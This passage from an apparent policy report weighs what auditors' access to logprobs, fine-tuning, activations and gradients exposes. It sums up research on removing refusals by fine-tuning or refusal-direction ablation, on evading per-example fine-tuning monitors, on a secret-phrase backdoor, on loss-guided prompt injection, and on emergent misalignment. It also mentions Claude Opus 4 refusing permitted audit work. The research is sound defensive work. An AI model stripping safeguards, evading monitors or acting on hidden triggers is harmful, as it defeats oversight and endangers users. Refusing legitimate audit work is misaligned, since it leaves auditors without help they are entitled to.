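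Their proof concerns a much larger table than the output layer, with one row for every possible beginning of a text and one column for every possible continuation. Each entry is the logprob of the continuation's last token, minus the average logprob over the whole vocabulary. If this table is close to low-rank, a limited number of beginnings largely determine the entries for all the others, so an algorithm can learn the model without querying it on every text. The output layer is low-rank by construction, but low rank in the larger table is only an approximate pattern that researchers have observed in real models.

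The theorem has two demanding conditions. One is that the attacker can submit any text and receive the logprob of every token in the vocabulary. The leading commercial APIs don't support such queries, although Golowich and colleagues describe them as common and supported by many APIs. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) lists GPT-5 and Claude as returning no probabilities, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service as returning five per token, and GPT-4 and Gemini as returning twenty. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so twenty is about 0.02% of the number that the theorem requires. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model that provided full logits.

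The other condition is that the low-rank approximation improves quickly as its rank increases. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, Golowich and colleagues found that the error fell roughly in proportion to the rank raised to the power −0.1. At that rate, halving the error requires increasing the rank about 1,000-fold. The theorem requires much faster improvement, as the researchers acknowledge.

A simplified version of the algorithm produced a copy of a story-writing model with 8 million parameters. The copy wrote mostly readable sentences, though in one of them a baby bear "soundly looked down the newspaper".

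*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) proves an earlier theorem that doesn't require the attacker to see any probabilities. The attacker only needs to supply the start of a text and receive a random continuation, which is close to what many APIs offer. However, the theorem's condition on the model is stricter. The probabilities of the model's continuations must be exactly low-rank, as they are in hidden Markov models, an older and much simpler kind of language model. Golowich and colleagues report far more structure in the logits of modern models than in their raw probabilities, so the theorem does not directly apply to them.

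These theorems are more relevant to auditors than to customers. AL3, the highest level of access that Charnock and colleagues propose, includes full logits and would meet the first condition of the 2025 theorem. The remaining obstacles would be the second condition, which real models don't satisfy, and any limit on the number of queries. A developer that offers "logprobs" should therefore specify how many, because giving twenty per token discloses far less than giving them for the whole vocabulary, even though both would count as grey-box access.

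### Numerical precision

Scores can also reveal the number format a developer uses to run a model. Computers can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and using fewer bits makes a model cheaper to run but its calculations less precise. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, ICLR 2026) infers the format of a model's logits from a single API response containing 20 logprobs. It reports that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used the 16-bit BF16 format.

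The researchers could not verify these results for commercial models. The method misidentified one 8-bit format as another in 11% of cases when they tested it on a small public model whose logits they had rounded themselves. It also shows only the precision of the logits, and a model may use other formats in its inner layers.

Their post about the work, *precision extraction*, calls the leak "relatively minor" and points out that adding random noise to the logprobs would prevent it. It also suggests using the leak to detect when a provider has quietly switched to a cheaper, less precise version of a model. This would interest auditors because their findings may not apply to such a version, and the model's text output alone might not reveal the change.

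Rounding can reveal information even when an API returns no probabilities. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) found that if customers can adjust token scores, the tokens the model chooses can reveal its original logits, including a shared constant that even a complete list of logprobs leaves out.

### Hidden prompts

Companies that build products on a language model often give it instructions that users cannot see. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to reconstruct such prompts from logprobs. They used the low-rank structure to compress each list of scores to the length of the hidden dimension without losing information. This made it practical to use scores from many words of the answer. An earlier logprob method had used only the scores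 from the first word.

They tested two versions of Meta's Llama 2 7B, the original model and a version trained for chat. The figures below are the percentage of prompts recovered word for word:

| Model and type of prompt | Asking for the prompt (best wording) | Earlier method using only text | New method using logprobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat version, general instructions | 0% | 21% | 51% |
| Chat version, coding requests | 0% | 17% | 60% |
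| Chat version, assistant conversations | 0% | 1% | 13% |
| Original version, general instructions | 37% | 41% | 51% |
| Original version, coding requests | 62% | Not reported | 48% |
| Original version, assistant conversations | 65% | Not reported | 35% |

Logprobs made a large difference for the chat version, which never output its exact prompt when asked. For coding requests and conversations, simply asking the original version for its prompt recovered more prompts than the new method did, so withholding logprobs would have protected little. With the newer Llama 3 8B Instruct, the method recovered 33% of general instructions and 5% of conversations. Nazir and colleagues suspect that this model's more thorough safety and instruction training made recovery harder.

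The attack uses about as many scores as the model's hidden dimension for every word of the answer, so a few probabilities are not enough. The researchers trained the second model on answers to two million prompts. They did not try the attack on a commercial model.

This leak hardly matters with a vetted auditor if the developer already shares the hidden instructions, as it would at AL1, the lowest of Charnock and colleagues' access levels. The risk is greater for businesses that put confidential material in a prompt and rely on the API to keep it from their users.

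### Details that the answer leaves out

Logits can also reveal facts about an input that are irrelevant to the question. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters to say in one word whether a particular object appeared in an image. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to predict other facts about the image from the scores for that word.

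The scores for "yes" and "no" contained little beyond the answer and signs of image quality, but longer lists of scores contained much more. Guessing would give the right colour for the object about 12% of the time. Classifiers that used one score for each layer of the model, roughly 30 to 40 scores, were right 60% to 84% of the time, depending on the model. Classifiers that used the model's internal activations were right 78% to 85% of the time. The colour was easier to predict because some of the questions mentioned it, but the classifiers also beat chance on properties that the question left out.

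Fedzechkina and colleagues repeated the test with only the top 20 scores visible, as in some commercial APIs. Accuracy on colour fell to between 30% and 56%. Accuracy at detecting whether a photograph contained a person, when the question was about something else, was 52% to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. The limit therefore removed most of this signal, but not all. In tests on two of the properties, as few as 100 queries were enough to train a classifier that did better than chance.

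Someone who uploads a picture already knows what is in it, so the leak matters only when someone else sees the scores. This could happen in an audit if a developer removed the images and prompts from customers' conversations and gave the auditor the logprobs, assuming they were anonymous.

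## How does fine-tuning access weaken a model's safeguards?

Unlike access to logits and logprobs, which only reveals information about a model, fine-tuning access lets an outsider change how the model behaves. Refusing dangerous requests is often among the first behaviors the model loses. Customers can fine-tune a model without having its weights. They upload examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer they want, and the developer trains a private copy of the model on its own servers. The customer then uses the copy through the API, and the original model stays unchanged.

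### Why refusals are easy to undo

Developers train a language model on examples of refusals until a word such as "Sorry" is much more likely to follow a dangerous request than the beginning of an answer. This tendency to refuse depends on the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, not on a separate component. Fine-tuning changes those weights, so it can weaken the tendency.

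Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write out what a fine-tuning service calculates. Given m examples, it looks for the change in the weights, Δθ, that makes this sum as small as possible:

−log p(a₁ | s₁, u₁; θ + Δθ) − … − log p(aₘ | sₘ, uₘ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ stands for the original weights, s for the standing instructions, u for the user's message and a for the answer the customer wants. Each term is the penalty from the kettle example, applied to a whole answer. The sum covers only the customer's examples. It doesn't increase if the new weights also make "Sorry" less likely after a request for a weapon, so nothing in the calculation prevents that change.

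A model with safeguards usually still has dangerous knowledge. Refusal training doesn't try to remove it, and Che and colleagues found that even training meant to remove it often fails. An attacker therefore only has to get the model to answer, not teach it anything dangerous. In a test on Llama 2 7B Chat, Qi and colleagues raised the share of harmful answers from 0.3% to 50% with five weight updates. They concluded that the safety training of the time made only fairly superficial changes to a model.

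### The first studies, in 2023

Fine-tuning a model on harmful data, such as examples that answer dangerous requests, can weaken its refusals. Harmless data, such as everyday instructions with sensible answers, can accidentally have the same effect. Attackers can disguise harmful data so that each example looks innocent to a screening system.

Qi and colleagues tested all of these on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They then gave the model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5. A few weeks later, *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar attack on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A human evaluator judged whether each of the model's answers to 59 test prompts gave useful help with the harmful request.

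| Model | Training data | Estimated cost | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | Under $0.20 | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 harmful examples | Not reported | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | A public collection of harmless instructions | Not reported | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | The same harmless collection | Not reported | 0.3% | 16.1% |
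| GPT-4 | 340 harmful examples | Under $245 | 6.8% | 94.9% |

In the GPT-3.5 and Llama rows, "harmful" means the answer received the worst possible rating, so those percentages are not directly comparable with the GPT-4 result. The two starting figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo differ because the researchers used different standing instructions.

The original GPT-4's 6.8% came from four mild requests, including one for tax advice. The fine-tuned version kept almost all of its general ability, scoring 81.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 82.0% for the original. Of 16 harmful requests that were more complex, it answered 10 immediately and the other six after further conversation. Most of the $245 was for writing and sorting the examples. Zhan and colleagues estimated that the training itself would cost about $63. They had to extrapolate because OpenAI did not yet sell GPT-4 fine-tuning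 to the public.

OpenAI took part in this work to test its own defences and afterwards began to filter some harmful prompts, but the researchers' training examples still passed the filter. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) describes a filter for GPT-4 that did block openly harmful datasets. Harmless datasets passed, and training on them raised the model's average harmfulness score from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5.

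That is a much larger effect than Qi and colleagues found with harmless data, so how much such data weakens safeguards seems to depend heavily on the model and the data. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may partly forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. A later survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), also concludes that apparently harmless data can weaken safeguards about as much as a deliberate attack.

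Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, which is a problem for audits even when nobody is dishonest. A company might fine-tune a model to answer questions about its products, then release a version with weaker refusals than the one auditors examined. Auditors will learn little about these copies from the original model unless they also test what ordinary fine-tuning does to it.

### Newer models

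By 2025, OpenAI and some other providers were screening training data, so the attacks of 2023 no longer showed what a customer could do. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then allowed customers to fine-tune, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. They gave each model 60 harmful requests and scored its answers from 0 to 1, based on whether it refused and how specific and convincing the answer was.

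Training GPT-4o on harmful examples alone gave it a score of about 0.35, while the most effective method the researchers tried brought nearly every model close to the maximum. A training job cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. Of the four OpenAI models whose general knowledge they measured afterwards, only GPT-4.1 mini got noticeably worse. In several cases, newer models were more vulnerable than older ones.

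Screening still limited the damage. Google's Vertex AI did not screen training data, so Murphy and colleagues could use it to compare openly harmful data with data that would have passed the other companies' checks. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, the openly harmful data increased harmfulness by about 50 percentage points more than the data that would have passed. The difference was only 10 to 20 points on Gemini 2.0 Flash, because data that would have passed already brought that newer model close to the maximum.

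Murphy and colleagues conclude that releasing any fine-tunable model amounts to releasing its "evil twin", equally capable and without safeguards. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI similarly argues that closed models with a fine-tuning API are much closer in risk to models with public weights. Both are right about what the tuned model will answer, but a developer that keeps the weights can still record how a customer uses the tuned model, place a filter in front of it, or delete it.

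### Checking the data and the tuned model

Most screening systems examine training examples one at a time. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, tested the limits of this approach in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service using only examples that were harmless when read individually. The tuned models correctly answered 98% to 100% of held-out multiple-choice questions about explosives and copyright violation.

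The researchers then built a stricter monitor that checked each question and answer while the tuned model ran. It blocked two earlier attacks on 66% to 77% of the questions. With the new attacks, the model still answered 82% to 100% of the questions correctly. A better monitor of the same kind would not solve the problem, because each item it examines is harmless by itself.

Davies and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions and do not consider their attack the most practical one. Their result is therefore better evidence about the limits of a defence than about the danger from a typical attacker. It also does not show how well a provider could defend against such attacks by examining many examples together.

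In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and asked it to score the risk of each fine-tuning job from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight attacks from earlier research, all of which had passed OpenAI's checks, and on five harmless jobs. The agent examined each job 20 times with each set of tools.

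The table gives the share of attacks it detected at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless jobs:

| What the agent could use | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to the original and tuned models | 1.4% |
| A standard safety test | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| The training data, questions and a standard safety test | 35.6% |
| The training data, questions and a safety test that the agent could adapt to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
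| All of the previous row, plus summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

Questions and standard tests revealed little on their own because many of the tuned models behaved safely unless prompted in a particular way. The agent learned what to look for from the training data, as the auditors in the hidden-objective game seem to have done.

These figures are less precise than they look, because the agent audited only five harmless jobs, 20 times each, so a 1% false-alarm rate is one mistaken audit. At that rate, removing the agent's ability to run code reduced detection from 56.2% to 4.2%. But when Egler and colleagues allowed 5% false alarms, the two versions had almost equal detection rates, 60.1% and 59.5%. Some of the false alarms may also have been partly correct, since harmless training can weaken a model's refusals.

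Even a reliable 1% false positive rate would be a problem for a large service. If 10 of every 10,000 jobs were attacks, the agent would flag five or six of them, along with about 100 honest customers. A provider could use the agent to choose jobs for human review, but could hardly let it close accounts automatically.

Egler and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent because the more capable Claude Opus 4 had stricter safeguards, which led it to refuse to examine some of the material the job required. This problem is familiar to auditors.

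### What the training loss gave away

A fine-tuning service can leak information without producing a harmful model. Many services report the training loss, the penalty described above, so that customers can see whether the training is working. Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Fun-tuning*, found that they could also use the loss values from Google's service to estimate how likely Gemini was to produce a text of their choosing. Logprobs contain this kind of information, and several companies had already restricted them partly to keep it from attackers.

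They used it to improve prompt injections, instructions hidden in a web page, an email or a piece of code that make a model disregard what its user asked. On 40 test cases, the success rates were:

| Target model | Handwritten injections | Search guided by random numbers | Search guided by the training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

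The middle column shows that roughly half of the improvement came from trying many variations, and the rest from the leaked values. The attacks cost less than $10 in total because Google did not charge for fine-tuning at the time. However, each test case took about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The potential victims were other people using the unmodified Gemini. A safety test of the tuned model would have found nothing wrong, and Labunets and colleagues say Google could not have distinguished their fine-tuning jobs from harmless ones. They informed Google in November 2024. In April 2025, Google restricted the settings customers could choose, so that customers could no longer match the reported values to individual inputs. Such limits also give honest customers less control over their training.

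A developer that lets an auditor fine-tune a model but withholds logprobs should therefore check what the training reports contain. At AL2, the middle access level proposed by Charnock and colleagues, the auditor would have both fine-tuning access and logprobs, so the reports would give them little extra information.

### A discovery made through the same services

In *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025), researchers used fine-tuning access to train GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model also began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, saying that AI should enslave humans, giving dangerous advice and acting deceptively. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

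*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026) gives a longer account of fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, and weaker models hardly showed the effect.

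The researchers ruled out several simple explanations by training other versions for comparison. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Based on these comparisons, they suggest that the model learns something about the intentions behind its answers as well as their content. Other groups have since produced similar results by training models on bad medical, legal and financial advice.

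Emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusals in the 2023 studies. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, whereas models trained to stop refusing complied with them but did not turn hostile in ordinary conversation. A model could therefore pass a safety test that only counts refusals and still recommend hiring a hitman when a user complains about her husband.

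Researchers limited to public weights would probably have found a weaker version of this effect, since the original coding task affected OpenAI's models most. But Betley and colleagues needed an open model to study how the behaviour developed. They saved copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B every ten training steps and measured the probabilities of particular answers. They found that, given how the model's skill at the narrow task and its wider misbehaviour developed, a developer could not prevent the misbehaviour just by stopping training early.

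Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded the model's activations on the test questions before the narrow training and could use them to predict how badly it would answer individual questions afterwards. If this works on frontier models, a developer or an auditor with access to activations could get some warning of which questions to test.

Outside researchers discovered emergent misalignment through fine-tuning access. The finding is useful to developers because their own staff and customers often train models on flawed data. But the same experiments showed another way to make a misaligned model, and Egler and colleagues included two versions of it among their eight attacks.

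### Who can still fine-tune a frontier model

OpenAI is closing its public fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's timeline, organisations that had never used the service lost access on 7 May 2026. On 2 July, the company cut off those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new training jobs until 6 January 2027.

Even these customers cannot fine-tune OpenAI's current models. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, which covers training on example answers, lists only the GPT-4.1 family. Its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide, which covers training on a grading program's scores of the model's answers, lists only o4-mini. These models date from 2025 and are too old to count as frontier models under Brundage and colleagues' definition. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, and it will retire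 GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027.

The timeline does not include a reason for the closure. Tessl, a software company, links it to newer models needing less fine-tuning. The attacks may have played no part in the decision, but the closure has the same effect as a strict security measure.

According to its May 2026 documentation, Microsoft still offers fine-tuning on its Foundry platform to customers with an Azure subscription. In 2025, the company said that it rejects a job if the training data contain harmful material above a set level of severity, and that it tests the finished model for harmful answers before the customer can use it.

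In mid-2025, Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 2.0 Flash without screening their data, and Amazon offered fine-tuning of Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku with screening. Either company may have changed its terms since then. Claude 3 Haiku was more than a year old at the time, so the Claude model that customers could fine-tune was far from Anthropic's best.

### Defences, and what they cost an auditor

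Data screening stops careless attackers and could be much better than it was in 2023. Qi and colleagues ran three moderation tools on 100 openly harmful examples, and none flagged more than 27% of the answers. GPT-4 flagged all 100 when given a suitable rubric. Screening fails against disguised data and can do little about accidental damage to safeguards, because the data that cause it are harmless. It also requires the provider to inspect material that customers may regard as confidential.

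Strict screening would block some of the most informative tests auditors can run. To test whether a model could help with a biological weapon, an auditor may need to train it on dangerous biology, as researchers do when they use tampering to measure hidden abilities. A filter that rejected insecure code would have prevented researchers from discovering emergent misalignment in GPT-4o.

Testing the model after training catches damage that was not evident from the training data, including accidental damage, but an attacker can evade a standard test. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only when a prompt contained a secret phrase. It gave harmful answers to 4.2% of the ordinary test prompts, little more than the original model, and to 63.3% when the phrase was added. Testing also helps only if providers do it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised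 the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models in its risk framework (Fortune, 2025).

Requiring a model to pass such a test before it can be used would defeat the purpose of many audits, because the auditor may have deliberately trained the model to be unsafe. The developer could instead let the auditor question the failed model in an isolated environment and then delete the model.

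Providers can also intervene during training. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 examples of refusals into their 100 harmful ones, the rate of harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23%, still well above the 1.8% measured before fine-tuning. Adding refusals probably helps most with accidental damage to safeguards. In an audit, it would prevent the auditor from measuring how the model responds to the auditor's data alone.

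Some researchers try to make safeguards that survive any later training by building them into the model's weights. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that attackers could get around such safeguards without any training if the model still had the harmful knowledge. Developers should not yet rely on these methods when deciding who gets fine-tuning access.

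Fine-tuning cannot change filters that run outside the model. A customer who has removed every refusal still has to get the question and the answer past a separate program. Davies and colleagues showed that a customer can get past filters that judge each exchange separately, but their attack delivered only the letter of a multiple-choice answer, which is much less than detailed instructions. However, filters also prevent an auditor from seeing how the model would have responded without them. Developers can solve this by switching the filters off for particular accounts, an option that Charnock and colleagues include even in their lowest level of access.

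Vetting users is the only one of these defences that can make an audit easier. If the developer knows who is training the model and records every job, it can relax the screening, skip the test and remove the filters for that person. The remaining dangers are that the auditor is dishonest or that someone steals their password. Fine-tuning access also adds less risk when the auditor already has a version of the model without safeguards, because the refusals that training could remove are already gone.

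Vetting excludes people the developer has not thought to invite. Labunets and colleagues found Google's leak through the standard service, and a company choosing its own testers might not have picked a team to study its training reports. The AI Evaluator Forum's rule is that evaluators should be able to fine-tune a model wherever customers can, which gives them much less access as public services close. After 6 January 2027, the rule would not entitle evaluators to fine-tune anything through OpenAI's own service, so auditors will have to make a separate case for that access.

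## What do activations and gradients expose?

Fine-tuning lets an outsider change a model without seeing inside it. To look inside, an auditor needs what Casper and colleagues call white-box access. The term covers several permissions with very different risks: reading a model's activations, changing them while the model runs, computing gradients, and holding a copy of the weights. A developer can allow any of the first three while keeping the weights on its own servers.

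Auditors use each permission for different tests. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) sorts many of these tests by the access they need.

| Permission | What an auditor can do with it | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Reading activations | Train probes for lies, invented facts or awareness of being tested | The text the model is processing; the hidden dimension |
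| Changing activations | Strengthen or suppress a trait and see whether the behaviour follows | Answers the model would normally refuse to give |
| Computing gradients | Find which parts of an input drive an answer; look for hidden triggers | Prompts that defeat safeguards; in small networks, the weights |
| Holding the weights | All of these, plus any training or test the auditor can devise | The whole model, permanently |

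### Reading activations

Activations directly reveal a model's hidden dimension, which is the length of each activation vector. Carlini and colleagues spent up to $800 to find it through an API. The final layer is also at risk when an outsider knows its inputs. In 2021, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues recovered the private final layer of language models whose earlier layers were public. An auditor who can read both the last activations and the logits is in a similar position.

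Activations can also give away the text that produced them. In the kettle example, replacing "kettle" with "pan" would change the list at the final "the". Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different texts almost never produce the same list. If r(s) is the list at the last token of a text s, their theorem states that

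s ≠ s′ ⇒ r(s) ≠ r(s′)

with probability 1, for a standard language model that starts from random weights and trains for any finite number of steps. Someone could deliberately build an exception, for example by giving two words identical entries in the model's input table, but ordinary training would not produce one. The researchers also made about 5 billion comparisons between the lists for different prompts and found no match.

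Text can be hard to recover even when its list is unique. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore built a recovery method that needs a copy of the model and the activations at every position in one layer. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tested another method that needs the same access.

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng et al., 2025) also considers an attacker without the weights, and its example is a dishonest safety auditor. This auditor can read activations and run their own texts through the model, then uses the results to train a second model that turns activations back into text.

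| Source | Model and layer | Attacker had the weights | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, one layer | Yes | 20 tokens | 100% of tokens correct |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, one layer | Yes | 10 tokens | 100% of tokens correct |
| Słowikowski and Majewski | GPT-2 Small, last layer | Yes | 10 tokens | 97.5% of prompts exactly right |
| Dong and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, middle layer | Yes | A medical question of 4,112 tokens | Token match of 87 out of 100 |
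| Dong and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, middle layer | No | Instructions averaging 26 tokens | 61% exactly right; token match of 97 |
| Dong and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, middle layer | No | Long mental-health questions | 2% exactly right; token match of 91 |

The token match is an F1 score, which penalises both missing and extra tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues needed only one graphics processor to recover prompts on the small models, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt on GPT-2 Small and about nine minutes on Llama 3.1 8B.

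The two rows without the weights are the most relevant to an audit, because an auditor of a closed model would probably not have the weights. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the attacker trained on about 9,500 texts. The attack worked less well on text unlike its training examples, and on long coding questions the token match for the same model fell to 60. Dong and colleagues also tried defences such as adding noise and reducing numerical precision, but none stopped this attack without making the activations much less useful.

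Logits are a poorer source of text than activations. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) recovered natural text from logits, but only passages of up to 17 tokens, on models with at most 3 billion parameters, and its method needed the weights.

Text recovered from activations is a security risk if the activations come from customers' conversations, or from a test whose questions the developer wants to keep secret, but not if the auditors wrote the prompts themselves. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a company storing activations is in effect storing its users' exact words and should have the same legal duties as if it stored the text. In experiments by Fedzechkina and colleagues, activations also revealed almost everything the researchers looked for in a picture, including the colours of background objects that the question had not mentioned.

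The averaged activations that Goyal and colleagues used to detect lies would probably reveal less, since the attacks in the table use a separate list for every token. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from a single list as an open problem. However, averaging does not guarantee protection. Słowikowski and Majewski note that earlier researchers reconstructed text from the single lists that some models produce to summarise a sentence.

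### Changing activations and the refusal direction

An auditor who can change a model's activations can test whether an internal signal causes a behaviour or merely accompanies it. Anthropic did this when it suppressed its models' awareness of being tested. An auditor can also use this access to switch off a model's refusals.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that one direction in each model's activations largely controlled refusal. A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers that someone can add to the activations or remove from them. Removing the refusal direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

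An auditor who can read activations can find the refusal direction, but removing it requires permission to change activations or a copy of the weights. An auditor with the weights can make the change permanent. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports that this edit takes a few hundred example prompts and a single graphics processor, with no training on harmful answers. The auditor can then use the edited model to see what the original would do if it did not refuse. As with fine-tuning, the ability to remove refusals adds little risk if the auditor already has a helpful-only version.

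Young tested whether the finding still holds by making the same kinds of edit to an older and a newer release of five open models. The figures below are the percentage of 972 harmful prompts that each model refused, according to an automatic judge.

| Newer release | Before any edit | After the basic single-direction edit | Its predecessor after the same edit | After the most effective edit tested |
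|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89.9% | 74.3% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.3% | 90.1% | 73.8% | 0.6% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84.1% | 68.3% | 33.5% | 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.6% | 28.5% | 32.8% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 88.5% | 54.6% | 20.6% | 18.0% |

The basic edit left more refusals in four of the five newer models than in their predecessors, and it did not work at all on Gemma 4. But for every model in the table, some other edit worked. On Mistral Small and both Qwen models, the most effective edit was a refined way of removing a single direction, so the basic edit's poor results on those models do not show that refusal had spread to other parts of the model. On Gemma 4 and Olmo 3.1, the most effective edit did not rely on a direction.

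Young limited the search effort and how far each edit could change the model's other behaviour, so a more determined attacker might do better. He also ran each edit only once on the larger models. Repeat runs on the two small models suggest that a result can vary by about nine percentage points by chance, so the smaller differences in the table are unreliable.

Refusal also seems to work differently in different models. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) reduced the refusal rate of OLMo-3-7B from 25% to zero by removing one direction, and the model's moral judgements hardly changed. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning could lead to a refusal or reverse one. The edit that worked best on Gemma 4 also outperformed direction-based edits on GPT-OSS-20B, according to an unreviewed report by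 the edit's developer, which Young cites.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Refusing to help with a crime and declining a question with missing information corresponded to clearly different directions in the models' activations. Adding any of these directions made a model refuse more requests of every kind. By contrast, removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that were unclear or beyond their abilities.

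A model that has stopped refusing may still recognise a request as harmful. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues found separate activation directions for harmfulness and refusal, and that the harmfulness direction could persist under prompts that suppressed the refusal direction. An auditor who can read activations could therefore tell whether a model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and answered anyway. These faults need different fixes, and the text of the answer might not show which one occurred.

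Some developers try to train models to resist such edits. On Llama 3 8B, one method Young cites cut the success rate of removing the refusal direction from 53% to 10%. He also cites a test of defences against fine-tuning, in which an attacker who tried 96 versions of an edit still succeeded 79% to 98% of the time.

### Gradients

Gradients can reveal the weights of a small network much faster than its outputs can. Suppose a network with secret weights takes two numbers, a and b, and returns 2a + 5b if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. With a = b = 1, the output is 7, which many other pairs of weights would also give. But the gradient with respect to the inputs is (2, 5), which are the weights. If the network had a thousand inputs, one gradient would still give all the weights.

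*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar result for two-layer networks, which combine many such units. The number of gradients the attacker needs depends on the size of the network but not on the number of inputs. In the paper's experiments, practical versions of the attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than attacks that used only the network's predictions.

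Nobody has publicly extended this to a full language model, probably for several reasons. In the example, the gradient stays the same as long as the sum is positive, so it shows the weights directly. A language model has dozens of layers, and its gradient at the input mixes the effects of all of them and changes with every text. As Khilar showed, many different sets of weights can produce the same outputs, and those sets would also produce the same input gradients. These obstacles do not prove that sharing gradients is safe. Researchers have recently recovered a whole synthetic block without gradients, and an attacker who also had gradients might need fewer queries.

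Gradients for the weights can also expose the text that the model is training on. Słowikowski and Majewski cite several methods that reconstruct training examples from these gradients. A developer avoids this risk if it lets an auditor compute gradients on the auditor's own text, but sharing gradients from its private training data may reveal that data.

The more immediate danger is that gradients make it easier to search for prompts that defeat safeguards. Without gradients, an attacker has to change a prompt, see what happens and try again. A gradient estimates the effect of many possible changes at once. Nikolaou and colleagues measured how much this helps in recovering a prompt from activations. A search guided by gradients recovered every prompt, taking 28 seconds on average. One that tried words in random order also recovered every prompt but took more than an hour.

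Labunets and colleagues provide the closest measurement in this literature of how much gradients would help someone attack a commercial model. Using the training loss to guide attacks raised the success rate on Gemini 1.0 Pro from 61% to 82%. Gradients would probably help more, because the loss is only one number per text, whereas a gradient also shows which parts of the text to change.

Such a search produces a short prompt that an auditor could remember or write down, and that might work for anyone with an ordinary account. Limits on copying files from a protected environment therefore do less to contain this risk than to protect the weights. But an auditor who finds such a prompt before release gives the developer a chance to fix the fault.

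### What carries over to closed frontier models

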